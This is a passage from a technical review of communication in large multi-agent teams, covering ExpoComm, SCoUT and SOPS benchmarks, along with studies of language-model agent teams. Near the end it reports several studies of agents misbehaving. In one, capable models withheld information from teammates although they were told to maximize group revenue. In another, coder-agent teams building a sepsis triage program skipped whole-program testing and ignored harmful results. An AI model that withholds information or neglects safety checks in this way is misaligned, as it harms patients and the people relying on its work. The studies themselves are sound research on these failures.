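Lo, Foerster and colleagues developed this approach for teams of three to five agents in *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023). They argue that agents' messages are partial views of the same state, so messages sent at about the same time should be similar. Their agents did better than agents with autoencoder messages in all three tasks. When they also trained the messages with gradients from the receivers, as in DIAL, results generally got worse. ExpoComm nevertheless trains its messages with both the receivers'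 gradients and an auxiliary loss, which has a weight of 0.1.

In the infrastructure task, every agent observes how much time has passed, so agents could achieve a low contrastive loss by sending only the time. Their messages would match within a step and differ between distant steps, but would contain no information about the components. Training therefore still relies on the reward to make messages useful.

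### Pursuit and battle

Li and colleagues ran six of their twelve tests on MAgent, the platform that includes Battle. Three used Battle, with 20, 42 and 64 agents, and three used a pursuit game, with 25, 45 and 61 agents. In the pursuit game, agents earn points for tagging fleeing opponents and lose points for failed attempts. The opponents followed policies trained beforehand. Agents had a small field of view and earned individual rewards. Li and colleagues tested each method with one recipient per agent and with ⌈log₂ N⌉ recipients per agent.

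ExpoComm generally did better than both independent Q-learning without messages and a method in which agents communicate with their nearest neighbours. It also generally beat CommFormer where CommFormer fitted into memory. In a recorded Battle game with 64 agents, the team using one-peer ExpoComm gathered enough agents at the front to outnumber its opponents, then surrounded the survivors. Agents without messages reacted only to what they could see. But in the pursuit game, CommNet, which averages everyone's messages, did about as well as ExpoComm. *SCoUT* (2026) later compared both versions of ExpoComm with other methods in Battle at several team sizes.

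### A hundred components to maintain

The other six tests come from *IMP-MARL* (Leroy, Morato and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated maintenance problems. Each agent looks after one component that slowly develops a crack. The agent sees a probability distribution over the crack's size, and at each step it can inspect the component, repair it or do nothing. The team pays for inspections, repairs and the risk that the whole system fails. It also pays a fixed campaign cost at any step when at least one agent inspects or repairs, so agents can save money by acting at the same time.

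The task has three versions. In the uncorrelated version, components start with independent damage, and the system fails when too many of them have failed. In the correlated version, initial damage is related across components, so inspecting one also gives information about the others. The environment gives every agent a shared summary of this information, even without messages. In the wind farm version, two agents look after each turbine, and one turbine's failure risk does not depend on the others.

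The scores below are percentage improvements over the best of a set of hand-written maintenance rules, averaged over five training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. All the teams train with QMIX, and the version listed as QMIX has no messages. "Several" means six recipients for 50 agents and seven for 100. The random graphs use the same system as ExpoComm, except that each agent receives from one or several randomly chosen senders.

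| Task | No messages | Random, one | Random, several | ExpoComm, one | ExpoComm, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated, 50 | 26.42 (3.43) | 24.91 (3.77) | 26.62 (2.03) | 27.31 (2.26) | 28.26 (2.51) |
| Correlated, 50 | 24.81 (4.16) | 34.63 (9.72) | 34.76 (5.07) | 43.82 (6.33) | 40.01 (3.19) |
| Wind farm, 50 | 62.45 (3.46) | 62.99 (3.02) | 61.70 (4.62) | 64.66 (0.26) | 65.19 (0.51) |
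| Uncorrelated, 100 | 12.86 (6.88) | 21.94 (5.97) | 18.36 (12.92) | 27.34 (13.32) | 27.81 (5.71) |
| Correlated, 100 | −40.20 (96.35) | −65.14 (65.08) | 9.84 (32.27) | 19.17 (23.94) | 17.25 (22.70) |
| Wind farm, 100 | 65.55 (0.53) | 66.70 (0.50) | 65.92 (0.87) | 65.26 (1.34) | 66.23 (0.38) |

The largest gain from messages is in the correlated task with a hundred agents. The average cost was 272 units for the silent teams and 157 for the one-peer teams, compared with 194 for the hand-written rules. The gap between the teams is 59 percentage points relative to the rules' cost, but the silent runs varied so much that its standard error is about 44, and five runs are too few to be confident of it. Costs varied less with messages, which suggests that messages may help mainly by preventing some runs from failing badly. The evidence is much stronger with 50 agents, where the gap is 19 points with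 a standard error of 3.4.

Messages barely matter in the wind farm because, as Leroy and colleagues point out, each agent needs to cooperate closely with only one other, the agent on the same turbine. The campaign cost still links all the turbines, but a large team has little chance of avoiding it because at least one component needs attention at every step.

Information can also arrive late, because the one-peer graph needs seven steps to reach a hundred agents. That is about a quarter of an episode in the first two versions, where episodes last 30 steps, and about a third in the wind farm, where they last 20.

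CommFormer is missing from the table because Li and colleagues excluded every method that needed more than 40 gigabytes of graphics memory. Its exclusion shows that learned links need a lot of memory with 50 or more agents, but not that a learned graph would have performed worse.

CommNet did run with 100 agents, but its score fell from 26.07 with 50 agents to −65.92 in the uncorrelated task, and from 26.14 to −82.76 in the correlated one. CommNet's average reaches every agent without a seven-step delay, so fast access to the whole team was not enough to prevent the drop. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, though, because CommNet also lacks ExpoComm's auxiliary losses.

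### What the graph itself contributes

The random graphs are a better test of the topology because they keep ExpoComm's memory and auxiliary losses. In the correlated task with 50 agents and one link each, the score rises from 24.81 without messages to 34.63 with random links and 43.82 with exponential ones. About half the gain therefore comes from communicating at all, and the rest from the choice of graph.

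Most of the gaps between random and exponential graphs are small relative to the variation between runs, but with the same number of links, the exponential graph scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table. The exception was the wind farm with a hundred agents and one link each.

Random links also spread information quickly, which makes them a strong competitor. If each of a hundred agents listens to one new randomly chosen sender at every step, on average fewer than three-quarters of them will have a given piece of information after seven steps. The one-peer graph guarantees that all of them will. In it, every agent also sends the same number of messages, whereas a random graph that fixes only how many messages each agent receives can overload some senders.

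The one-peer version, in which each agent sends to one recipient, worked about as well as the static version, in which each sends to six or seven. Li and colleagues write that the one-peer version did best in most of their twelve tests, although it led in only two of the six infrastructure tasks. On those six, it never scored far below the static version.

The ExpoComm paper also reports results with the method's other parts removed one at a time. Without memory, performance fell, especially in the pursuit game, which depends heavily on what happened a few steps earlier. Without the auxiliary loss, messages could make decisions worse. A good graph evidently isn't enough to make messages meaningful.

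A rule based on distances also works for teams of any size. A team that grows from 20 to 64 agents needs one extra distance, 32, but no new network weights. To test zero-shot transfer, Li and colleagues trained agents in small Battle teams, put the same policies into larger teams without further training, and had each pair of methods play 200 games. ExpoComm and the random graphs both transferred well, and ExpoComm did better when each agent had only one recipient. CommFormer could not be tested because its scores are tied to particular pairs of agents, and it has no scores for pairs that include new agents.

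### When the right partner is far away

The graph does not depend on what the agents do. The obvious design for the wind farm is to link the two agents on each turbine directly, which would need only 100 links and deliver a message in one step. ExpoComm places agents around the circle at random, so a message between two agents on the same turbine may need several jumps and mix with unrelated messages on the way. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do poorly when particular agents need to reach each other, or when agents interact through a physical network.

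They also assume that sending a message takes the same resources over every link. This is reasonable in a data centre, but two robots next to each other in the circle may be at opposite ends of a warehouse. Ying and colleagues restrict their own analysis to data centres and exclude wireless networks, where designers cannot choose the links freely.

Powers of two may not be the best distances either. In *Cayley Graph Optimization for Scalable Multi-Agent Communication Topologies*, Luo and Shao (2026) searched for the best seven distances for 1,024 agents, with links running both ways. They then simulated how a message spreads when a quarter of transmissions fail. The message reached 90 per cent of the agents in about 17.8 rounds with the optimized distances and 33.3 with powers of two. But a full exponential graph of this size uses ten distances, up to 512, and the limit of seven stopped it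 at 64, removing the long jumps that make it fast. The simulation shows that better distances exist when links are scarce, but it involved no learning agents.

Deng and colleagues bring back some learning with SOPS, a system that starts from the static exponential graph and trains a small network to decide which of the graph's links to use at each step. With a hundred agents, the network scores 700 possible links instead of 9,900, and the same network works for teams of other sizes. They report higher rewards than existing methods. In the wind farm, an agent could learn to favour a direct link to the other agent on its turbine, but only if the other agent was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 places ahead. With a hundred agents in random order, the chance of that is 7 in 99.

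## SCoUT: learned groups and credit for single messages

SOPS lets an agent choose only among the few links in its fixed graph. In *SCoUT*, Vora, Puthumanaillam, Tsukamoto and Ornik let each agent choose its recipient from the whole team, and they trained teams of up to a hundred agents. To make the choice learnable, they sort the agents into temporary groups and estimate how much each message contributed.

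### One recipient at a time

A SCoUT agent sends at most one message per step. It can message any of its N − 1 teammates or stay silent, so it has N options, and the team has about N^N possible communication graphs.

| Possible graphs | N = 20 | N = 64 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of links | 10^114 | 10^1214 | 10^2980 |
| At most one recipient per agent | 10^26 | 4 × 10^115 | 10^200 |
| At most one recipient, in the sender's own group | 10^14 | 6 × 10^57 | 10^100 |

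Most of the saving comes from the limit of one recipient. The last row assumes that agents are split into equal-sized groups and can send only within their own, with 4, 8 and 10 groups at the three team sizes. SCoUT uses the same numbers of groups in Battle, but its groups only make some recipients more likely and never rule any out.

In Battle with a hundred agents, each agent's network needs 21 outputs for the physical action, 2 for the decision to send and 100 for the recipient, rather than an output for every possible communication graph. But the number of recipient outputs depends on the team size, so a policy trained with 64 agents has no output for a 65th. Vora and colleagues trained a new policy for each team size, whereas ExpoComm can move to a larger team without further training.

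### Groups that last ten steps

During training, SCoUT repeats the following cycle:

1. Every ten steps, a grouping network turns what it knows about each agent into 64 numbers and compares them with a learned prototype for each group. The result is a soft membership, such as 70 per cent in one group and 30 per cent in another. Random noise varies the memberships, so training tries different groupings.
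2. The memberships give every pair of agents an affinity, which is high when the two tend to belong to the same groups.
3. At each of the next ten steps, every agent chooses an action, decides whether to send, and picks a recipient. The affinity multiplies each candidate's chance of being picked.
4. A message of 96 numbers arrives at the following step. If an agent receives several, an attention rule combines them into a weighted average, called the mailbox. The weights depend on how well each incoming message matches the recipient's own.
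5. A critic predicts one future reward per group from the state of the whole environment. An agent's baseline is the average of these predictions, weighted by its memberships.

Suppose an agent in a team of a hundred has no preference among its teammates. Its affinity is 0.8 with each of the nine others in its group and 0.02 with each of the remaining 90. The affinities add up to 7.2 inside the group and 1.8 outside, so the agent picks someone in its group 80 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent without the bias. An outsider would need a score from the agent's own network 3.7 higher than a group member's to be equally likely to be picked.

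The critic needs only ten outputs for a hundred agents, one for each group. If an agent belongs 70 per cent to a group with a predicted reward of 10 and 30 per cent to a group with a predicted reward of 4, its baseline is the weighted average, 8.2. The critic's input still describes the whole environment, so grouping shrinks only the output.

Two signals train the groups. One favours memberships that give an agent a higher predicted reward than shuffling the groups' predictions would. The other favours high affinity between agents when a second critic predicts that their messages will be useful to each other. Another term keeps the groups similar in size. Early in training, a high temperature makes all memberships nearly equal, so the groups hardly affect who talks to whom. Lowering the temperature later makes the memberships more distinct.

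After training, SCoUT discards the grouping network and both critics, so the agents must choose recipients without the affinities that guided them. It is not obvious how they can do this in Pursuit, one of the two test games, because pursuers start in random places and each sees where its neighbours are but not which agents they are. Each agent picks a recipient by number, so it cannot deliberately address a neighbour unless earlier messages have revealed who is nearby.

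Vora and colleagues measured how often messages stayed within a group. In Battle with a hundred agents per team, 41 per cent did. If recipients were chosen at random, the share would be 10 per cent with ten equal groups and higher with unequal ones. For example, it would be 28 per cent if one group held half the team and the other nine shared the rest equally. Most messages in Battle still went to agents outside the sender's group at every team size.

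### What one message is worth

SCoUT estimates a message's value by removing it from the recipient's mailbox. COMA similarly evaluates an agent's action by changing it while keeping the other agents' actions fixed.

Suppose one of the 96 numbers in a message warns of an enemy to the north, with 1 for a definite sighting and 0 for none. Three messages reach the same agent. A contains 1 and has a weight of 0.5, B contains 0.5 and has a weight of 0.3, and C contains 0 and has a weight of 0.2. The mailbox then contains

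0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65

Suppose also that the critic predicts future reward as 4 plus 6 times this number, which gives 7.9. To find A's credit, the algorithm removes A and rescales the other two weights to add up to 1, so B gets 0.6 and C gets 0.4. The mailbox falls to 0.3 and the prediction to 5.8. A's sender gets a credit of 7.9 − 5.8 = 2.1.

| Message removed | Remaining weights | Mailbox | Predicted reward | Sender's credit |
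|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.65 | 7.9 | |
| A | B 0.6, C 0.4 | 0.30 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| B | A 0.71, C 0.29 | 0.71 | 8.3 | −0.4 |
| C | A 0.63, B 0.38 | 0.81 | 8.9 | −1.0 |

C's sender learns to stay silent in such situations, because its message took weight away from a useful one. B's sender also gets negative credit, although its warning was correct, because the warning was weaker than A's. When the prediction is a linear function of the mailbox, as it is here, the three credits cannot all be positive, because a message gets positive credit only if it is better than the average of the others. A neural network's predictions can be nonlinear, which loosens this restriction. A message that arrives alone is compared with an empty mailbox.

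The rule can miss the value of repeated information. If messages A, B and C all contain the same warning, removing any one leaves the average unchanged, so all three senders get zero credit whatever the critic predicts. Yet the warning would be lost if all three stopped sending it. Vora and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not capture how messages interact.

The credit trains the decision to send. To train the choice of recipient, the second critic predicts how useful a message would be to each possible recipient. The sender's credit for this choice is the chosen recipient's predicted value minus the average. Training still involves pairwise computation, with up to 9,900 predictions per step for a hundred agents. Neither credit compares the message sent with other messages the agent could have sent.

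This approach removes much of the cross-agent noise from a sender's learning signal, but it makes the signal depend on the critic's predictions, including those for mailboxes that never occurred.

### Battle with 20 to 100 agents per team

In the Battle tests, each method controlled one team for 4 million training steps. Its opponents followed a policy trained beforehand with independent Q-learning. Each game lasted at most 200 steps, and the team with more survivors won. The figures below are percentages of games won, with the average percentage of opponents killed in brackets.

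| Method | 20 per team | 64 per team | 81 per team | 100 per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCoUT* | 100 (95) | 100 (98) | 100 (99) | 100 (99) |
| ExpoComm, one-peer | 0 (11) | 95 (94) | 96 (72) | 96 (75) |
| ExpoComm, static | 0 (3) | 0 (1) | 60 (57) | 65 (36) |
| Independent Q-learning, no messages | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (7) | 0 (0) |
| CommFormer | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

SCoUT won every game. With a hundred agents per team, it killed half its opponents in 31 steps on average, while one-peer ExpoComm took 101 steps in the games where it reached that point.

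Vora and colleagues conclude that earlier methods degrade as the population grows. One-peer ExpoComm's kill results did worsen from 64 agents upward, but it lost every game with 20 agents per team and won nearly every game with 64 or more. Something other than team size must therefore explain its failure at 20.

The number of neighbours is one possible explanation for the static version's results. Both versions of ExpoComm used seven neighbours at every team size. ExpoComm's rule gives seven for 81 and 100 agents, but five for 20 agents and six for 64. The static version won no games with 20 or 64 agents, and most games with 81 and 100. This may be a coincidence, especially as the one-peer version did well with 64 agents.

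The maps also differed in size. Li and colleagues had tested ExpoComm with 20 agents per team on a map of 45 by 45 cells and trained it for 5 million steps. Vora and colleagues put the same number of agents on a map of 25 by 25, which made it about three times as crowded. ExpoComm can evidently learn something with 20 agents, because Deng and colleagues trained it at that size and found that it kept some of its ability with teams of 64 and 81.

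The silent team's results are even harder to interpret. It used independent Q-learning, the same method that trained its opponents, and two equally well-trained teams should each win about half their games. But it lost every game and killed almost no opponents, so its score is weak evidence of how well a team can fight without messages.

CommFormer's zeros at the two largest sizes come from unfinished training. After six days, about four times as long as SCoUT needed, it had completed roughly half the planned steps with 81 agents and 35 per cent with 100. This is good evidence that CommFormer is slow to train, but not of how well it would have played after full training, though it also failed with 20 and 64 agents.

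Each policy played with 20 random seeds, which vary the game but not the training. The results show that the trained SCoUT policies play consistently, but not how often a new training run would produce such a policy. Small differences in wins also mean little, because a team that wins 95 per cent of its games in the long run has a 36 per cent chance of winning 20 in a row. The two 96 per cent figures in the table (96.0 and 96.4 before rounding) cannot be shares of 20 games, which come in steps of 5 per cent. The gaps in kills and speed are much larger and harder to explain by luck in the games.

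More fundamentally, the methods differ in more than their messages. SCoUT trains with proximal policy optimization and a centralized critic, whereas Li and colleagues built ExpoComm on independent Q-learning for Battle. In Ren's earlier Battle tests, every actor-critic method beat every Q-learning method in ordinary games, so some of SCoUT's lead may come from its actor-critic training. Testing SCoUT with its communication channel closed would help settle this, but Vora and colleagues' comparisons do not include such a version.

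### Catching evaders with and without the two aids

Vora and colleagues used Pursuit to test SCoUT's parts separately. Pursuers try to catch evaders that move at random. To catch one, they must occupy every free cell next to it, which takes four pursuers in the open, three along a wall and two in a corner. Each pursuer that takes part in a catch earns 5 points, and there is no other reward. Unlike the all-ones game, Pursuit never requires more than four agents to act together, so the first reward doesn't become exponentially rarer as the team grows.

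Every game had five pursuers for every two evaders and lasted up to 500 steps. The figures are the average percentage of evaders caught.

| Method | 20 pursuers | 40 pursuers | 60 pursuers | 80 pursuers | 100 pursuers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCoUT* | 94 | 93 | 89 | 90 | 88 |
| SCoUT without message credit | 72 | 18 | 28 | 29 | 58 |
| SCoUT without grouping | 57 | 10 | 14 | 37 | 41 |
| ExpoComm, one-peer | 86 | 58 | 62 | 72 | 69 |

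With 40 pursuers, removing the message credit reduces the catch rate from 93 to 18 per cent, and removing the grouping reduces it to 10 per cent. The version without message credit trains the communication choices using an ordinary estimate of how much better things went than expected. The drop to 18 per cent is consistent with that estimate being too noisy to learn from.

But the losses from removing the credit do not keep growing with the team. They fall from 75 percentage points with 40 pursuers to 30 with 100. One reason may be that the map grows more slowly than the team. The smallest game has one pursuer for every 80 cells and the largest has one for every 36, so pursuers in large teams are more likely to surround an evader by chance. The dip at 40 could also come from an unlucky training run, which the evaluation seeds cannot rule out.

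Without the grouping, the agents lose their bias towards certain recipients, and the critic that predicts a value for each group no longer works. The drop from 93 to 10 per cent could come from poor choices of recipient, noisier training of the physical actions, or both. A version that kept the critic and removed only the bias would separate these explanations.

Both reduced versions also did worse than ExpoComm at every size. They still have to learn when to send and whom to address, but with less help, and a badly trained channel can be worse than none. The table doesn't include a version of SCoUT that sends no messages, so it can't show whether the two aids make messages valuable or mainly keep them from disrupting the team.

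The full system caught every evader in 70 per cent of games with 20 pursuers, 50 per cent with 40, and none with 100. This drop follows largely from the number of evaders. If each of 40 evaders had an independent 88 per cent chance of being caught, a team would catch them all in only 0.6 per cent of games. The catch rate is the better measure of how the method scales, and SCoUT's falls by only 6 percentage points between 20 and 100 pursuers.

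SCoUT also requires choosing the number of groups and how long they last. Vora and colleagues tried 16 combinations in Battle with 64 agents and in Pursuit with 40. Eight groups lasting ten steps gave the highest reward in both games, and they used these settings at those sizes in the main tests. In Battle, using four groups worked badly however long the groups lasted. Each set of 16 runs took about four days, so they did not repeat the search for larger teams. Instead, they set the number of groups to the square root of the team size in Battle and to half the number of evaders in Pursuit.

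All of this evidence comes from two grid games with identical agents, and the published abstract limits the results to "homogeneous gridworld benchmarks". A team with one scout and 99 fighters would be a harder test of how agents choose recipients, because the scout would have to find the few fighters that need its report.

### Other ways to choose links in 2026

Deng and colleagues' experiments with SOPS offer a partial check on the Battle results. They trained ExpoComm three times with a hundred agents per team, and it won 93 per cent of games in the one-peer version and 67 per cent in the static version. Vora and colleagues reported similar figures at this size, 96 and 65 per cent. SOPS won 98 per cent, but Deng and colleagues did not test SCoUT.

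SCoUT's agents try a recipient and then receive credit for that choice, while SOPS passes gradients through its choice of links, much as DIAL passes them through messages. In a pursuit game with 25 agents, Deng and colleagues replaced SOPS's gradients with each of two trial-and-error methods, and the agents learned less well with both. Neither method used credit like SCoUT's, which is designed to reduce the noise in trial and error, so the result does not show which approach is better.

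Choosing links also helped when messages got lost. When Deng and colleagues deleted half of all messages at random after training, SOPS still won 74 per cent of Battle games with a hundred agents, compared with 46 per cent for one-peer ExpoComm and 39 per cent for the static version. In each of the six infrastructure tasks, however, SOPS led the better version of ExpoComm by less than two percentage points. Learned links seem to matter more in a battle, where useful partners change as the agents move, than in a maintenance task, where the components stay in place.

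Luo and Shao apply reinforcement learning to the graph instead of the agents. Their search scores each graph by how far apart its agents are and needs no reward from the task, so it avoids the problem of assigning credit to individual messages.

Another way to limit the choice is to let agents communicate only locally. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) does this for agents that must reach their goals without colliding. Local messages suit this task because collisions happen between neighbours. The paper's system, LC-MAPF, ran with up to 5,000 agents on maps of 256 by 256 cells. Each step took about 0.12 seconds with 1,000 agents and 0.65 seconds with 5,000, roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The main tests used at most 256 agents, and two earlier communicating systems were too slow to run on the largest maps.

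### Replaying a message's absence

SCoUT's critic estimates what would have happened without a message, because a game usually cannot return to an earlier moment and continue differently. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that teams of language models can avoid this problem. If the recorded text contains everything that determines what happens next, a program can delete a message and rerun the rest of the conversation. The difference in the final reward then comes from an actual run instead of a critic's prediction.

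Replaying takes much more computation than predicting. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes a replay method, C3, which removes or replaces individual messages and estimates the effect on the team's reward. The computation it needs grows with both the number of messages and the length of the conversation. In a conversation of a hundred equally long messages, deleting each one in turn and regenerating everything after it takes about as much computation as generating 50 full conversations. SCoUT needs only one extra prediction per message to compute a sender's credit.

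## Teams of language models: a shared language from the start

When a robot in the parcel example sends one of its four symbols, its teammates can't interpret it until they have learned a shared code in training. Large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots, already share a language. If one of them writes "the parcel is in the top left corner", another can act on the sentence the first time it reads it. The sender and listener don't have to discover a code together, which RIAL failed to do with only two agents.

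Language models can choose from far more messages than the robots, which had only four symbols. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens. This does little harm because training on human text has already made nearly all of them extremely improbable.

Agents can have a common language and still fail to share what they know. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models on a task where agents lose nothing by helping a teammate. The instructions told every agent to maximize the group's revenue, yet OpenAI's o3 reached only 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 per cent. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives for sharing helped these models, while explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that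 did not withhold information but shared it badly.

In many studies of such teams, researchers connect trained models and give them instructions but do not change their weights. Adding agents can't make learning harder in these experiments because no learning takes place, but it can still raise costs and worsen results.

### More agents on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

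- **Independent.** The agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Decentralized.** Every agent debates with every other in rounds.
- **Centralized.** An orchestrator divides up the task and checks the results.
- **Hybrid.** An orchestrator directs the agents, who can also exchange some messages directly.

The study covered 260 combinations of design, model and task, with the same prompts, tools and total computing budget for every design. The main experiments used at most four agents. In the table, a turn is one step of reasoning and response. The last two columns give the change in performance relative to a single agent.

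| Design | Turns per task | Extra turns | Messages per turn | Financial analysis | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | | 0 | | |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 0 | +57% | −70% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 0.41 | +75% | −42% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 0.39 | +81% | −50% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 0.24 | +73% | −39% |

Financial analysis splits up well because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. The planning task, set in the game Minecraft, is harder to divide well. A single agent can look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns. A centralized team assigned the lookup to one agent, the crafting to another and an inventory check to a third, even though all of them could already see the inventory.

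The fixed token budget explains part of the loss. Each task used about 4,800 reasoning tokens on average, which allows 667 tokens per turn for a single agent but only 108 for a hybrid team. A team with a larger budget might do better.

Kim and colleagues call the extra turns message overhead, but their formula counts turns, not messages. Multiplying the turns by the messages per turn gives about 11 messages per task for each of the three designs that communicate, so the hybrid team needed many more turns but didn't exchange more messages. It also had the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashing assignments, at 12.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for decentralized teams and 1.8 per cent for centralized ones.

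For a team of n agents, they fit the number of turns with the curve

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent has too little room to reason once a team exceeds three or four. But the curve runs through averages for different designs, so it mixes the effect of team size with the effect of design.

A smaller experiment did vary team size, using one, three, five, seven and nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, which is hard to reconcile with a firm limit of three or four. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, the decentralized team peaked earlier, and the centralized team gained little beyond five agents.

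The best predictor of whether a team would help was how well one agent did alone. Above a success rate of about 45 per cent, extra agents rarely improved the result. In a later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call this threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94 per cent of validation cases on two sets of tasks. Office tasks were one exception, with a single agent succeeding 63 per cent of the time and a decentralized team 66 per cent.

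Coordination can fail even in a team of two. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together performed worse than one alone.

### Thirty-two developers and a coordinator

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested much larger teams on eight web development tasks, such as building an online shop. They kept the roles and prompts fixed and used teams of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 24 and 32 agents. Tokens per agent fell at first and then rose, with the minimum at about eight agents in most tasks. They call eight the empirical optimum.

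The total number of tokens, however, rose throughout. A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose a project has a fixed cost F, each agent adds a cost c, and each pair of agents adds a cost d. The cost per agent is then

F/n + c + d(n − 1)/2

which is lowest when n = √(2F/d). If the fixed cost is 32 times the cost of a pair, the minimum is at eight agents, yet one agent is still the cheapest team overall. A low average cost per agent therefore does not make eight the best size. That would also depend on how good the software is, which this measure leaves out.

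Wu and colleagues then introduced a structured team in which specialists communicate mainly through a coordinator. A team of 32 agents has 496 possible pairs, but connecting one coordinator to each of the others takes only 31 links. On five tasks, the structured team completed 84 per cent of the required functions, compared with 51 per cent for MetaGPT, an earlier system with specialized roles. It also used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took almost six times as long. It completed slightly more functions than Claude Code, the single-agent baseline (85.7 per cent to 82.0), with similar token use but a longer running time.

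They did not repeat these comparisons at different team sizes. The structure reduces the number of possible links, but the experiments don't show that it changes how many agents are worth adding.

### Limiting what each agent reads

A coordinator with 31 specialists still has 31 sets of results to read. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, argue that this reading burden, which grows with the team, is a main reason large teams do badly. In their system, ScaleMAS, agents publish their results in a shared store instead of messaging each other or going through a coordinator. Each search of the store returns a fixed number of results, however many agents are writing to it.

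The search ranks results by relevance plus a citation weight. The weight starts at zero, and each new message that cites the result moves the weight a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1. If that fraction is a half, two citations raise the weight to 0.75. The weight also decays over time, so results that the team stops using sink in the ranking. When eight agents answered research questions, removing the weight lowered accuracy from 60.0 to 40.8 per cent.

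On the same questions, ScaleMAS's accuracy rose from 38.1 per cent with one agent to 65.3 per cent with sixteen. Qi and colleagues compared it with a debate in which every agent reads what all the others produce. Going from two debating agents to sixteen raised token use from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 per cent. Tokens per agent rose only from 2.8 million to 3.0 million, so most of the increase came from running more agents rather than from each one reading more.

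In a test with four agents, accuracy was 55.1 per cent with the shared store, 46.8 per cent when each agent could search only its own messages, and 38.0 per cent with no store. About half the gain from the shared store therefore came from access to teammates' messages, and the rest from each agent being able to search its own.

The largest teams, with 128 agents, looked for pairs of contradictory passages in software documentation and found 50.9 per cent of the planted contradictions, up from 29.4 per cent with sixteen agents. The debating teams never found more than 7 per cent. Wrong reports carried no penalty, so extra agents may have helped partly by making more guesses. The tests with 128 agents did not include a team whose agents worked separately, so they don't show how much communication helped at that size.

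### When checking is nobody's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found a failure that has little to do with the number of joint states or messages. They asked teams of one manager and eight coders to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on their data, so the agents had to choose a compromise.

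Teams chose less safely than a single agent running the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases that the teams' programs caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points with two other models, and 1 and 5 points with the remaining two.

Any of the coders could have tested the finished program, since they shared a workspace and could all run commands, but they tended to stay within their own modules. In the Mythos Preview runs, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, noticed harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix them when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

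Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on average. The difference shrank to 4 points once the analysis took account of whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it. One weakness is that a language model labelled these behaviours after learning each run's outcome, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The explanation also worked less well in a second task, a news recommender, where the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one model.

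Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This remedy changes the agents' instructions and requires no training. Every programming team had eight coders, so these experiments do not show whether the problem gets worse as teams grow.

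### Training a team on one result

Researchers can also train the models themselves with reinforcement learning, but this brings back the problem of credit assignment. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a lead agent that splits a broad question into parts and sends them to as many as ten subagents at a time. The subagents search for information in parallel and report back, but do not write to one another. All the agents use the same model with 4 billion weights.

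The training method makes several attempts at each question and scores each attempt by subtracting the mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token that any agent wrote during an attempt gets that attempt's score. A subagent that returned a wrong date in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely to do so again, just as the collector that walked away from a resource while its teammate picked one up becomes more likely to walk away again.

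The algorithm also averages over the agents in each attempt, so attempts with many subagents don't dominate training. Xu and colleagues chose a shared reward partly because agents might learn to exploit a more complicated one. They acknowledge that a shared reward cannot distinguish a bad plan by the lead agent from a subagent's mistake.

Training still improved the team's performance. The task was to compile tables of facts, which were scored on both accuracy and completeness. The trained team scored 40.0 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the same team before training and 28.1 per cent for a single agent trained on the same data. The untrained team got worse when the number of subagents reached ten, probably because the lead agent could not reconcile their conflicting answers. The trained team kept improving up to ten subagents.

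The shared reward probably worked for two reasons. The untrained team could already fill in part of a table, so it avoided the long wait for a first reward that stops learning in the all-ones game. The entries are also largely separate tasks, as in the counting game, where cross-agent noise grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

The researchers varied the number of subagents after training, so their results measure how well one trained team uses extra helpers, not how much harder training becomes as N rises. During training, they found that letting subagents launch their own subagents "explodes the state space" and made learning unstable, so they allowed only two levels. If each agent launched ten subagents, a third level would have increased the team from 11 agents to 111.

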